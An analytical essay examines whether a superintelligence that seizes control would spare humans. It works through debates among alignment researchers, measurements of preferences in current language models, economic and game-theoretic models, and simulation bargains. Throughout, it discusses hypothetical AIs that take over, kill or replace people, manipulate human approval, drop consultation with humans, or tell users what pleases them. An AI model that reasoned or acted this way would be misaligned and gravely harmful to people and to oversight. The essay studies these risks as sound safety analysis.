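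John Clark Levin, who published a response to Greenblatt in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die if an AI takes over. He thinks few scenarios end with half of humanity dead. People would fight back if the oceans began to boil, and they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Deaths would rise steeply once hospitals, power grids and armies had failed. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh trade-offs carefully, because today's models often defy people while in a state resembling hallucination or psychosis. A preference that matters only if the AI calculates trade-offs exactly would then have little effect.

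Levin's 89% isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 50%. Levin starts from all the ways superintelligence might turn out, and gives a 29% chance of extinction or near-extinction, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. The 89% seems to follow if a takeover happens only in the first two cases. That would leave out takeovers in which the AI kills hardly anyone, which is the outcome Christiano's argument is about.

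### What today's models prefer

Researchers can't question a superintelligence, but they can question its possible ancestors. The usual method is to make a language model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives of one animal species or of another. They then give each outcome i an average utility μᵢ and a noise level σᵢ that best fit the choices, so that the probability of choosing i over j is

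Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the model chose at random, the utilities wouldn't predict any choices that the researchers had held back. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that they predict such choices well, and better for larger models.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed this for seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices and did about equally well on animal species. The researchers then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

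Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat entries written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since entries written with an added plea for effort won 77% of the time. Some causes also made a difference. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models' entries won only about 40% of the time against entries with no cause attached. So a model can rank one species' survival well above another's without writing better entries for it. The test is limited, though, because it isn't clear that writing a better essay requires a model to give up anything it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did show up in their donation advice.

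The rankings aren't entirely stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's preferences among countries change with the context in which a company deploys it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' answers vary when researchers repeat a question, and that advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values. If later systems also lack this diversity, several superintelligences would give humanity fewer independent chances than the same number of people would.

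Some researchers ask models directly about willingness to pay. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) put eleven such questions to models, on topics including emissions, fresh water and ecosystems. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey on water quality in American rivers and asked them to advise a household on how to vote. One older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recommended the policy in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. The two newest, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved much more like economists' ideal respondents. They advised voting no as the tax rose, and valued larger improvements more highly. Their valuations were about four and six times the human averages.

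The effect of income on these answers bears on whether an agent's concern keeps pace with its wealth. If willingness to pay rises by η% when income rises by 1%, the share of income an agent would spend is proportional to

Wᶿ, where θ = η − 1 and W is its wealth.

When η is 1, the agent spends a fixed share of its budget. Human surveys usually find an η well below 1, while the two newest models in Alexander and Kling had values between 1.0 and 2.2. Suppose a household that would spend a ten-thousandth of its income on a species becomes a trillion times richer. If η is 0.5, that share falls by a factor of a million, to 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. If η is 1, the household still spends a ten-thousandth. On this measure, the new models come closer than people do to the kind of caring Christiano's argument needs.

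These results are not a reliable guide to a superintelligence's preferences. The models were advising on somebody else's money, at incomes between $35,000 and $75,000. Alexander and Kling point out that a simple rule, such as a fixed percentage of income, could have produced the same answers. They also stress that the tests show only that the answers are coherent, and that a model never pays the tax.

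Such measurements can show the direction of a preference more easily than its size. If a model consistently chooses human survival when nothing else is at stake, that is some evidence that it isn't completely indifferent, but it doesn't show whether the model would give up a thousandth of the universe for us or nothing at all. Researchers could ask whether it would give up a billionth, but a model that has learned to please its users has a good reason to say yes regardless of what it would do.

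It's also unclear what the trend towards coherence means for humanity. Christiano's argument relies on minds being messy, and a mind that becomes more coherent as it grows may be quicker to notice that its preference for being kind never ranks first. But a coherent mind can still have many preferences and divide its resources among them.

Yudkowsky makes a related point about people in his thread about sunlight. Nobody has ever offered an easygoing friend the universe, so his apparent lack of interest in running it is weak evidence of what he would do with it. Likewise, a language model's statement that it would spare humanity is weak evidence that it would, because no model has yet had to give anything up to do so.

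## What can cancel a weak preference that nobody else backs?

Suppose a superintelligence wants humans around and would spend up to a billionth of its resources on them if nothing interfered. It might still, for example, find a use for those resources that it likes better, or stop caring about humans after more thought. A household's concern for a fish can fail in most of the same ways, but the sum then loses only one household out of millions.

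### Something better for the same price

Soares argues that an agent won't spend even a millionth of its resources on humans if something close to humans would please it more. Similarly, people who only wanted to get to town gave up their horses when cars came along, though they had nothing against horses.

The substitute doesn't even have to be better if it is much cheaper. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* asks whether a fake could satisfy an AI's wish for living humans, as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. We can put this in terms of the all-or-nothing preference described earlier. Let e be the small weight the agent gives to having humans, and s the cost share of keeping real ones. A replica has a cost share of s′ and satisfies the preference to a degree v, between 0 and 1. The agent prefers real humans to the replica only if

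e(1 − v) ≥ s − s′.

Say e is a billionth, real humans require half a billionth and the replica requires a trillionth. Without the replica, the agent would keep the humans, since it would give up twice what they require. With the replica available, it keeps them only if it finds the replica at most about half as satisfying.

Christiano answers this by defining kindness as concern for whether the actual cows get what they want. A replica does nothing for the cow, so v is zero for a kind agent, just as a doll does nothing to satisfy a mother who wants her daughter to be safe.

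That answer defends his own argument but not some similar ones. Musk expects an AI to spare humans because it would find them interesting, but such an AI might learn just as much from a simulation. If an AI likes humans only because its training data was full of them, a good imitation may also satisfy it.

People accept substitutes for animals too. Suppose a million households would each pay $6 to preserve a marsh bird, and 90% of them would be just as happy with a film about it. The other 100,000 would still pay $600,000 in total, which might be enough.

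### What would the agent be preserving?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent would probably preserve the wrong thing. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI's preferences interact, so its other values would distort any wish to keep humans, as in the earlier screwworm example. They say an AI that had all our values at a low weight would get round to us once it had satisfied its other wants, but they distinguish this from an AI that had only some of our values. If it lacked only the love of novelty, for example, it might find the best possible day and repeat it for ever, though they don't expect that particular outcome.

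In one of their other illustrations, an AI governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. In another, an AI puts digitised brains in a simulated world and leaves them alone, and the first people to master the controls rule that world until the stars burn out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, expects that an AI that cared about something human-like would value an idealised human, and that actual people would be a poor version of what it wanted. He suggests very tentatively that, for a language model, this ideal might be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text.

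The agent might also store everybody as a brain scan and never run the scans. Greenblatt counts this as death, but in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* he argues that running the copies would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. Even then, some people would not accept the copy as themselves. Soares says most people he meets are sceptical that a copy would be them.

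Christiano's reply to all of this is the same as his reply about Soares's fish, that a helper can ask. He imagines a weaker species that can talk, waiting for humans to arrive. One member is sure that humans will remake the species' society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano doubts it, because respecting someone's preferences usually includes letting them run their own lives.

Soares answers that the creatures might not object. They might agree to every step and still end up in a state they would have refused at the start. For example, a woman accepts a small change to her brain that makes her less lonely. She then sees less reason to keep up with her friends, so she accepts a bigger change, and after twenty such changes she has no interest in other people. Soares compares this to teenagers who would commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy if they had the power.

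Another participant in the debate noted that a helper who is afraid of doing harm can leave the creatures alone. This seems a good answer as far as survival goes, because the helper doesn't have to work out what anybody would want after centuries of reflection. But it only works with an agent that cares what people want. An agent that likes having humans the way a collector likes having orchids has no reason to ask what they want.

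People who value wolves also disagree about what they want to preserve. Some want wild packs, while others would settle for a large enclosure or frozen embryos. They have to argue about it, and many would oppose a plan to breed friendlier wolves and let the old kind die out. A lone agent that wants to preserve humans would face no such opposition to its idea of what a human is.

### A stronger preference on the other side

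People spend some money on the welfare of animals and far more on eating them. One critic of Christiano used this to argue that a small preference for being nice to humans isn't enough, because the rest of the AI's values might easily outweigh it. If h is the value the agent would get from people being gone, apart from the resources it would save, it spares them only when

e ≥ s + h.

If e is a billionth and s is a tenth of that, a hostile preference worth more than nine-tenths of a billionth cancels the friendly one.

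Christiano was arguing against the view that an AI would kill people because it hardly cared either way. He excluded AIs with spite or other strong preferences against human survival from his argument. He thinks people kill cows only for a real gain.

Another participant thought that wealth would help, because starving people will not spare animals, while billionaires have all the meat they want and buy land for nature reserves. This is a good argument for appetites that can be satisfied, but an AI's appetite for energy may have no limit.

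Eating animals also shows why survival alone can be a poor measure. Chickens are unlikely to go extinct because people have a use for them, but that use does little to improve their lives. An AI might likewise keep billions of people and rewire their brains to approve of it, which *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also counts as death.

If tiny preferences for humans matter, so do tiny preferences for doing something else with the Earth. One commenter on the essay suggests an AI might want to maximise the planet's economy, its beauty or its supply of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replies that an AI could do something that destroyed the Earth and still keep people alive with fairly few resources. He also thinks an AI whose training left it with a harmful preference specifically about humans would, on reflection, probably replace it with a less specific one. But the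 AI might replace a kind preference specifically about humans for the same reason.

When conflicting preferences belong to different people, the opponents have to act visibly. A rancher who wants a valley's wolves gone must persuade a legislature or risk prosecution for poisoning the wolves. A single agent that holds both preferences can resolve the conflict without a public hearing, so the people affected may learn of it only when the agent acts.

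### Thinking it over

Habryka mainly argues that kindness would change in a mind that had thought about it for long enough. An AI of roughly human ability might care about existing people's preferences. As it became more intelligent, it would have to decide what counts as a person, a preference or even an agent, and each of those ideas might turn out to be confused. He thinks it more likely than not that he himself would end up giving existing beings no more weight than others that could exist instead.

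He compares this to how people stopped caring about gods. Somebody from an earlier age might be shocked that later generations would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make the crops grow. Those generations stopped because they came to think the gods didn't exist, not because they became harsher. Habryka expects different minds to end up with very different versions of kindness, few of which would do much for us.

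A reflective AI could also keep its concern for others but give the benefit to somebody other than us. Many people justify putting humans ahead of mice by saying that humans have richer lives. An AI that learned this principle might conclude that it should use our resources for beings with richer lives than ours.

Christiano replied that this is a prediction about what humans would do if they thought for a long time, and he doubts that humanity would collectively discard 99% of its kindness towards existing beings. Greenblatt agreed that most people, on reflection, would want to preserve those who wished to go on living. He added that many agents will make promises before they have finished reflecting.

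Even a 99% loss might not matter if it were spread evenly. A share of one millionth would shrink to ten billionths, which is still ten times the share at which Christiano thinks nobody would have to die. But in Habryka's example of the gods, the concern disappears for a reason, and an agent that accepts that reason has no cause to keep even 1% of the concern.

When many people hold a preference, a 99% loss can mean that one person in a hundred still cares. If together they had offered a millionth of all resources, they would now offer ten billionths. When a single agent holds the preference, the same loss can mean a 99% chance that the agent offers nothing. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to offer nothing. They mostly think that a preference for free people getting what they want wouldn't survive once an AI began to reflect and modify itself. Nobody has watched a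 mind go through such a process, and Habryka treats his uncertainty about his own conclusions as evidence that they could go almost anywhere.

### Rivals

A dominant agent has no competitors, but it may have to get through a period of competition first. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* optimistically assumes that during this period the early AIs are fairly kind, defences against runaway machines mostly work, and an agreement protects the Earth. Its author still guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that most biological humans would die or have to give up being human within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 years very unrealistic.

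Selection among AIs can cancel such a preference. AIs can copy and modify themselves, and one lineage that wants to seize as much as possible is enough to start the process. While the solar system has unclaimed resources, the others can be generous without losing out. Once those resources are gone, that lineage grows by taking from the others, and its descendants inherit the same tendency.

The essay's example of this temptation comes from Factorio, a video game about building factories on an alien planet. A player who was trying not to harm the native creatures gave up a convenient oil field because a colony was living there, and spent a long time finding another. Later a small colony kept attacking the growing base. The player never destroyed it, though doing so would have been easy and the player could already see how to describe it as mercy. The essay acknowledges that a game proves little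 about AIs, then turns to real empires, which often took what weaker peoples had.

Christiano's point that a trace of kindness is almost no handicap applies here too. Suppose that kind and indifferent AIs start out equally numerous, and that kindness costs a fraction k of growth in each generation. After n generations, the number of kind AIs for each indifferent one is

(1 − k)ⁿ.

| Growth that kindness costs per generation | Generations until there is one kind AI for every two indifferent ones |
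|---|---|
| A billionth | About 693 million |
| A millionth | About 693,000 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 10% | 7 |

The outcome depends on whether protecting people still takes few resources while AIs compete for power. Greenblatt argues that an AI that mostly cares about long-run power can do whatever the competition requires, so caring a little about humans needn't put it at a disadvantage. But he accepts that an all-out race could greatly increase the resources needed to save people. A competitor might have to stop and build huge shelters before the oceans boiled, and an AI that gave humans only a millionth of its concern could not justify that. He is fairly optimistic that the AIs would reach an agreement before then.

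Eli Tyre, another participant, thinks such an agreement will probably come eventually but might come too late. A small concern can save humanity only if the early AIs have it and learn to cooperate before selection removes it. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* warns that a year's delay could contain hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time.

Having many agents in charge is therefore a danger as well as a protection. Timber companies face a mild version of the problem, since one that spares owls may lose business to one that doesn't. A law helps by imposing the same cost on both. If a single AI gained an unbeatable lead early, it could stay kind without losing ground to rivals. The economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even this AI would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion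 years.

### The cost comes first

Keeping humans alive takes the largest share of an agent's resources just after it takes over. Suppose it then controls 20,000 gigawatts, roughly what humanity uses today. Eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts, or 4% of that. A billionth of the agent's power would be 20 kilowatts, enough for 200 people. Its supply would have to double about 26 times before a billionth could sustain everyone, and they would all die before that happened.

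A patient agent would instead compare what it gives up with everything it expects to own eventually. If its industry grows in proportion to the energy it invests, and doubles every year, setting aside 800 gigawatts from the start permanently delays it by about three weeks. If its industry doubles every month, the delay is less than two days. A patient agent could easily accept either delay.

Greenblatt suggests that the agent could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, so that the only delay would be the time it takes to move people into them. If people kept a star afterwards, that would use much less than 10⁻²⁰ of the agent's resources.

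The agent is also least secure at the start. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano considers it plausible that a weak AI would kill most humans because that was the easiest way to win a conflict. He thinks a very powerful AI would have no such need, since even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. People therefore have to survive the period when sparing them is risky for the AI before it becomes powerful enough to spare them using almost no resources.

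The agent might also never act on its weak preference. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* observes that people and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their other work. Greenblatt thinks an AI could fail in the same way, though he considers it unlikely. An agent rebuilding Earth's industry would at least have to notice the eight billion people living there.

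Countries often clear their forests while they are poor and start to protect them once they are rich, which is too late for some species. Because countries get rich at different times, an American with a clothing fortune could pay to protect forests in Chile. A lone agent has no richer neighbour who could pay for protection while the agent is still poor.

### One change of mind

Suppose that every century, each holder who cares about a species has a 1% chance of ceasing to care, and each holder who doesn't has a 1% chance of starting. In a large population, about half the holders will care at any given time, which is enough to protect a species that needs few resources. A single agent with the same chances of changing will also care about half the time, but if it has another use for the resources, the species will not survive the first time it stops caring. The chance that an agent that cares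 now will keep caring for 1,000 centuries is about one in 23,000.

Real populations are less steady than this, because people tend to change their minds together. The US Endangered Species Act passed almost unanimously in 1973, but it has been weakened in 2026. Its opponents had to act in public, though, and a later government can restore it. An agent that lets humanity die and then regrets it may have no way to bring people back.

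A single agent has an advantage over an electorate because it can bind itself, whereas voters can repeal this year's law next year. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers with advanced AI could write a constitution, build an AI whose goal is to enforce it and give that AI enough power to do so. A dominant agent could bind itself this way, or edit its own mind so that it could never stop caring. If either method worked, the 1% chance of a lapse would fall to zero, and people would be safer than any vote could make them.

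Agents usually have a reason to protect their goals from change, since a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. That reason is much weaker for a goal that gets only a billionth of the resources. An agent revising its own goals might carefully preserve the main ones and drop its kindness to humans as a minor inconsistency.

The agent would also have to bind itself early, while it still cared, when it would have had the least time to think about what humans are or what they want. If it got this wrong, a commitment firm enough to protect people from its later indifference would also keep it from correcting the mistake.

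## What could take the place of a coalition?

An agent will bind itself to protect people only if it cares about them at the time. If it doesn't, they need some other protection. Another powerful agent might care about them, or the dominant agent might have a use for them. Somebody far away might offer it something in return for sparing them, or its designers might have made it ask before it acts.

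### Several agents, one of which cares

Suppose n equally powerful AIs divide the world between them, and each independently has a probability p of wanting humans to survive. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Greenblatt guessed 35% for p, and the sceptical reader on Redwood's website guessed about 1%. The agents' outcomes may also be correlated, because companies may train their AIs by similar methods. The third column of the table assumes an 80% chance that shared methods give every agent the same outcome.

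| Number of agents | p = 35%, independent | p = 35%, mostly shared training | p = 1%, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 1% |
| 2 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 3 | 73% | 43% | 3% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% | 5% |
| 10 | 99% | 48% | 10% |

With mostly shared training, the chance never rises above 48%, however many agents there are.

An agent that cares about people must also be able to protect them. If it needs a majority of five independent agents on its side, the chance that people are protected is only 24%, lower than with a single agent. If it can buy protection from the others, one caring agent is enough. But it would have to pay for all of that protection with a fifth of the world's resources, so it would need to spend five times as large a share of its budget as a sole owner would.

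### What the agents could trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord studied bargains of this kind between people. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

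Two AIs could do the same. Suppose one controls the Earth and would gain 1 unit of whatever it wants by mining it, while another would give up to 3 units to keep humans alive. Any transfer between 1 and 3 units leaves both better off. A request to spare humans is easy to add to a larger deal. Ord mentions independent senators who hold the balance of power and trade their votes on major bills for the one policy they care most about.

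A deal has to leave each party better off than having no deal. When no single option does that, Ord suggests a lottery between two options, or one option with a side payment, and he finds that side payments usually work better for both parties. People on Earth also have reason to prefer a side payment, because a lottery over their survival could be acceptable to both AIs even though it might end with everyone being killed.

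Moral trade can even remove protection. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give the same amount to its opponents. They realise that their gifts would cancel out, so they give the money to Oxfam instead. Similarly, if one AI was spending resources to protect humans and another was spending as much to get rid of them, they could agree to stop and build something they both liked. Humans would then be without that protection if another agent wanted their land.

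### Why the agents might not agree

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. In his example, Victoria has to trust that Paul has given up meat. They can check once a year and end the deal if either has cheated, which gives both a reason to keep to it. An AI could likewise pay another AI for human survival in yearly instalments. That works as long as the AI being paid values the remaining instalments more than the Earth. If it stops, the buyer can only withhold the next payment.

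Victoria also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and contracts do little to secure it. An AI with no plans for the Earth would have a reason to pretend that it had some, so that somebody would pay it to leave people alone. A buyer that suspected this might refuse to pay, sometimes even when the AI's plans were real.

If several agents care, each may also wait for another to pay. Suppose k agents each value human survival at v, any one of them could secure it at a cost of c, and they must decide without knowing one another's choices. If they all use the same strategy, each waits with the probability q that makes paying and waiting equally good. Paying costs c, and waiting loses v only if the other k − 1 agents wait too, so

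qᵏ⁻¹ = c/v.

The chance that nobody pays is qᵏ, or q times c/v. If c is a thousandth of v, this is always below 0.1%, so free-riding hardly matters. But if the preference is weak, v may be only slightly larger than c. If c is nine-tenths of v, there is an 81% chance that neither of two caring agents pays, whereas one caring agent alone would pay. Agents that can make binding agreements would avoid this problem by splitting the cost.

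Even superintelligent agents may fail to agree and end up in a war that wastes resources they could have shared. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a strategy can be best given what an agent knows beforehand and still turn out badly. For example, suppose an AI can either take a guaranteed half of a disputed region or demand 80% of it, which succeeds against four rivals in five. The demand brings it 64% on average, even if a fight leaves it with nothing. But if two AIs both make that demand, they fight over a region where people may be living.

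Forethought argues in *Convergence and Compromise* that the most likely route to a very good future is for some people to converge on the right moral view and then trade or compromise with the rest. It also thinks threats or majority bans could spoil those trades. Its *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a possible present-day example of such a ban: most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best goods one could buy. Four AIs could similarly forbid a fifth from keeping humans, even if the fifth offered to pay.

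### An agent that wants what people make

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks what would happen if no AI cared about human welfare at all. He imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. He makes people's position worse step by step and finds that the AI often has a reason not to take everything.

People start out strong enough to punish theft, but a sanction deters the AI only if they would be willing to carry it out. If a theft would cost them $10 million and punishing it would cost $4 million, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If punishing it would cost $12 million, they are better off doing nothing, so the AI steals the zinc.

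Then Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish, but gives it equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory. Suppose the AI can steal 100 tonnes of zinc this year and 20 tonnes in every later year, after people have left, or it can skim off 40 tonnes a year and they will stay. Let S be the haul in the year of the theft, s the yearly haul afterwards, T the amount it can skim, and δ the value it puts today on a tonne it will get next year. It skims if

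δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With these numbers, it skims if δ is at least 0.75.

If the AI has no rivals, or if the rivals collude, people can't leave. But they will produce less if the AI takes everything, so the same condition determines whether it will tax or rob them. This is Olson's encompassing interest with an AI as the ruler. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more predatory.

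In the last case the AI has no long-term stake and gets only one chance to take from people, so they produce just enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, so if it wants more it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI pays if the zinc it will receive later is worth more to it than ignoring people and doing something else. Otherwise it leaves them alone at subsistence.

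Payment in advance partly answers an objection from Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it for breaking it. People who have already been paid don't need to rely on its word.

### If people make nothing worth taking

All of this assumes that people produce something the AI can't get more easily without them. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. Likewise, an AI better than people at making zinc might leave the work to them and use its own computing power for interstellar engineering.

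But the lawyer can't copy herself or turn the resources her secretary uses into a better typist. An AI could build more machines, so it would be limited less by attention than by energy and materials, which people also use. It would gain from keeping people only if they produced more for it than machines would with the same resources.

We can add this option to Thompson's model. Let R be the zinc that machines would produce each year from the land and energy people use, and K the one-off cost of replacing people with machines. The AI prefers taxing people to replacing them if

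T ≥ R − (1 − δ)K.

Suppose the tax brings 40 tonnes a year, machines would bring 45, and replacing people would cost 200 tonnes. If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 25 and the AI keeps people. If δ is 0.99, it is 43 and the AI replaces them, because a very patient AI is willing to spend 200 tonnes to gain 5 tonnes a year. With these numbers, people are safe only if δ is between 0.75 and 0.975. Patience protects people from robbery in Thompson's model, but it also puts them at risk of replacement once machines can do slightly better.

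Trading on credit has the same problem. People who produce only for subsistence have no stock of zinc to steal, but there may still be ore under their houses.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more to stop greater harm. But an AI that needs nothing from people has no reason to accept what they can offer. Their survival would again depend on whether the AI, or someone with influence over it, cared about them.

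Even where the model works, survival may not be pleasant. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and says it would give them healthcare, food and education if that raised their output. An owner with only this motive would have no reason to look after someone who could never work.

### Buyers who are far away

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who can't communicate or affect each other. Each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other is doing the same. Suppose two sisters have lost touch, and each lives near a grave that matters to the other. Each tends the grave near her because she knows her sister well enough to expect her to do the same.

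If such trades are possible, distant civilisations could pay a superintelligence to spare humanity by making things it wants in their own part of the universe. They could then form a sum again. If civilisation i would pay bᵢ, and the agent thinks there is a probability qᵢ that it really will, sparing people is worthwhile when

q₁b₁ + q₂b₂ + … + qₙbₙ ≥ C,

where C is what the agent gives up. Suppose it gives up one planet. If a million civilisations each offered 20 millionths of a planet, and the agent gave each offer a 10% chance of being real, the offers would be worth two planets to it. This resembles the Samuelson condition, except that it adds up expected payments instead of valuations. The civilisations could also free-ride on each other, and no law could make them pay.

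David Matolcsi makes a more specific proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He imagines that humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its aims and goes on to settle much of the universe. Humanity then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build a superintelligence. If an AI takes over a simulated world but commits to leaving the people on Earth alone, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms those people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before committing, it gets at most a server to run on.

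An AI that takes over the real world could not tell that it wasn't in one of these simulations. If it spares Earth, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it isn't. It should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is at least one in eleven.

The simulators can't raise that chance for free by running more simulations, because they then have less to give each AI. Let w be the share of civilisations like ours that succeed, and B the total that each of them sets aside for rewards. If the AI cares about resources in proportion to their amount, and thinks it equally likely to be any of the AIs in its position, the number of simulations cancels out, and sparing people is worthwhile when

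wB ≥ (1 − w)C.

If 20% of civilisations succeed, each has to set aside four times what the AI would lose, rising to 99 times if only 1% succeed. The loss may be more than one planet, because sparing people could delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by Toby Ord that a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for competition from aliens, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than a hundred-millionth. At a 1% success rate, each successful civilisation would then need to set aside about a millionth of everything it owned.

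### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was replying to Soares's essay "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things". Soares argues that an AI with a sophisticated decision theory still cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. Suppose developers release an AI in the hope that it will later share the universe with them, but can't tell whether it will. Their decision to release it doesn't depend on whether it will share, so it gains nothing by sharing. If they understood its mind well enough to tell, Soares thinks they could probably build a friendly AI instead.

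The simulation proposal avoids this objection because the simulators watch what the AI does before they reward it, but Soares has other objections that do apply. He sees no reason to think that simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans. They might instead reward it for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that anyone who simulates Earth as it was just before superintelligence is quite likely to be descended from people on Earth. This is plausible, but he admits that the AI might think of so many other possible simulators that it would ignore them all.

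Soares also expects an AI to notice when it is in the real world, which contains far more computing power than any simulation its makers could run. Matolcsi agrees about simulations on today's computers, but thinks a civilisation spanning many galaxies could fool a young AI, so he wants the AI to commit before it becomes much more intelligent. The proposal therefore works only on an AI that is intelligent enough to take over the world and understand the offer, but not yet to check it.

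Soares and Matolcsi disagree most about how many civilisations succeed. Soares says that a 20% credence in success doesn't mean that 20% of possible futures succeed, because the outcome may already be nearly certain even though we don't know what it is. He estimates that if success took 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the survivors would struggle to buy the losers a single star with everything they had. Matolcsi answers that we should also count civilisations that don't start from our present position but are similar enough to ours, such as ones that branched off 200 years ago and handled AI better. He is probably right that this makes 75 coin tosses too pessimistic, but nobody knows how similar a civilisation has to be for the AI to take its offer seriously.

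The survivors would also have to want to give up some of their resources. Soares suspects they would do more good by using the resources themselves, since one large flourishing universe may be more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi says many people would give up a few planets to save Earth elsewhere, and he promises to do so himself if he ever can. A small committed minority could provide enough, much as a few thousand donors can fund a lawsuit over a whale. But if everyone in the successful civilisation came to agree with Soares, or a majority stopped the minority from giving up the resources, there would be no offer.

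Even if the bargain works, it may come too late for many people. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for every person the AI kills, but a few planets are worth very little compared with a better chance of winning the universe. An AI that expected rivals might therefore still use weapons of mass destruction to take over. Soares allows that aliens might buy stored scans of human brains from an AI that had killed everyone, and give the people somewhere to live. He regards that as relying on the aliens' kindness, and Matolcsi's view is similar, since both scenarios require somebody else to care about humans and have the resources to act on it.

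### An agent that asks first

Developers might instead try to build a superintelligence that doesn't act on its own judgement alone, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). He wants it to be humble, taking seriously the chance that those who disagree with it are right. It should be cautious, testing changes in small steps and waiting to see how others react. And it should be multilateral, seeking the approval of humans and of differently designed AIs before acting, without manipulating them.

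Schwitzgebel worries about agents that do whatever they calculate to be best. If an action takes only one person, and 99% of people think it is a mistake, anyone in the remaining 1% can still carry it out. Suppose three superintelligences each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the world would be better without humans. The chance of disaster is 27% if any of them may act alone, but 0.1% if all three have to agree.

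Caution could protect people even if the agent had no preference for them. Humans already exist, and killing them would be about as disruptive as an action can be, so a cautious agent would leave them alone unless it had strong reasons and wide agreement. Schwitzgebel compares this to Edmund Burke's case for slow reform after the French Revolution. The agent would need only a reluctance to make large changes, not a budget share for humans. But that reluctance would have to be strong enough to outweigh everything the agent could gain by using the Earth.

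The proposal leaves the hardest part to the developers, who would have to make the agent humble and keep it humble as it learned more. A dominant agent would face no penalty if it stopped consulting people. If it still needed their approval, it might learn to get that approval by changing what they wanted. It could also fall behind rivals that didn't wait for approval.

Schwitzgebel also compares the agent to a Daoist who values the world's patterns and lets them be, or to a nature lover watching wild animals. One reader of his post worried that such an agent might come to care more about natural beauty than about what people think, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. The reader later added that the agent would feel free to manage people or experiment on them. A nature lover may protect a herd of deer for decades without consulting them, so consulting people matters at least as much as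 leaving them alone.

### Dividing power in advance

Most of these protections are easier to arrange before one agent becomes dominant. In Thompson's model, people do best while they are still able and willing to punish theft. Once an AI can evade any punishment, they can only hope for rivals, patience or a buyer. A law that limits how much power any one AI or company may hold therefore has to take effect while courts can still enforce it.

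The AIs that share power would also need to differ in their training. If each AI has a 35% chance of caring about people, five independently designed AIs are more likely to include at least one that cares than a thousand AIs with mostly shared training. But if any one of the five could kill everybody, people would need the others to be able to stop it.

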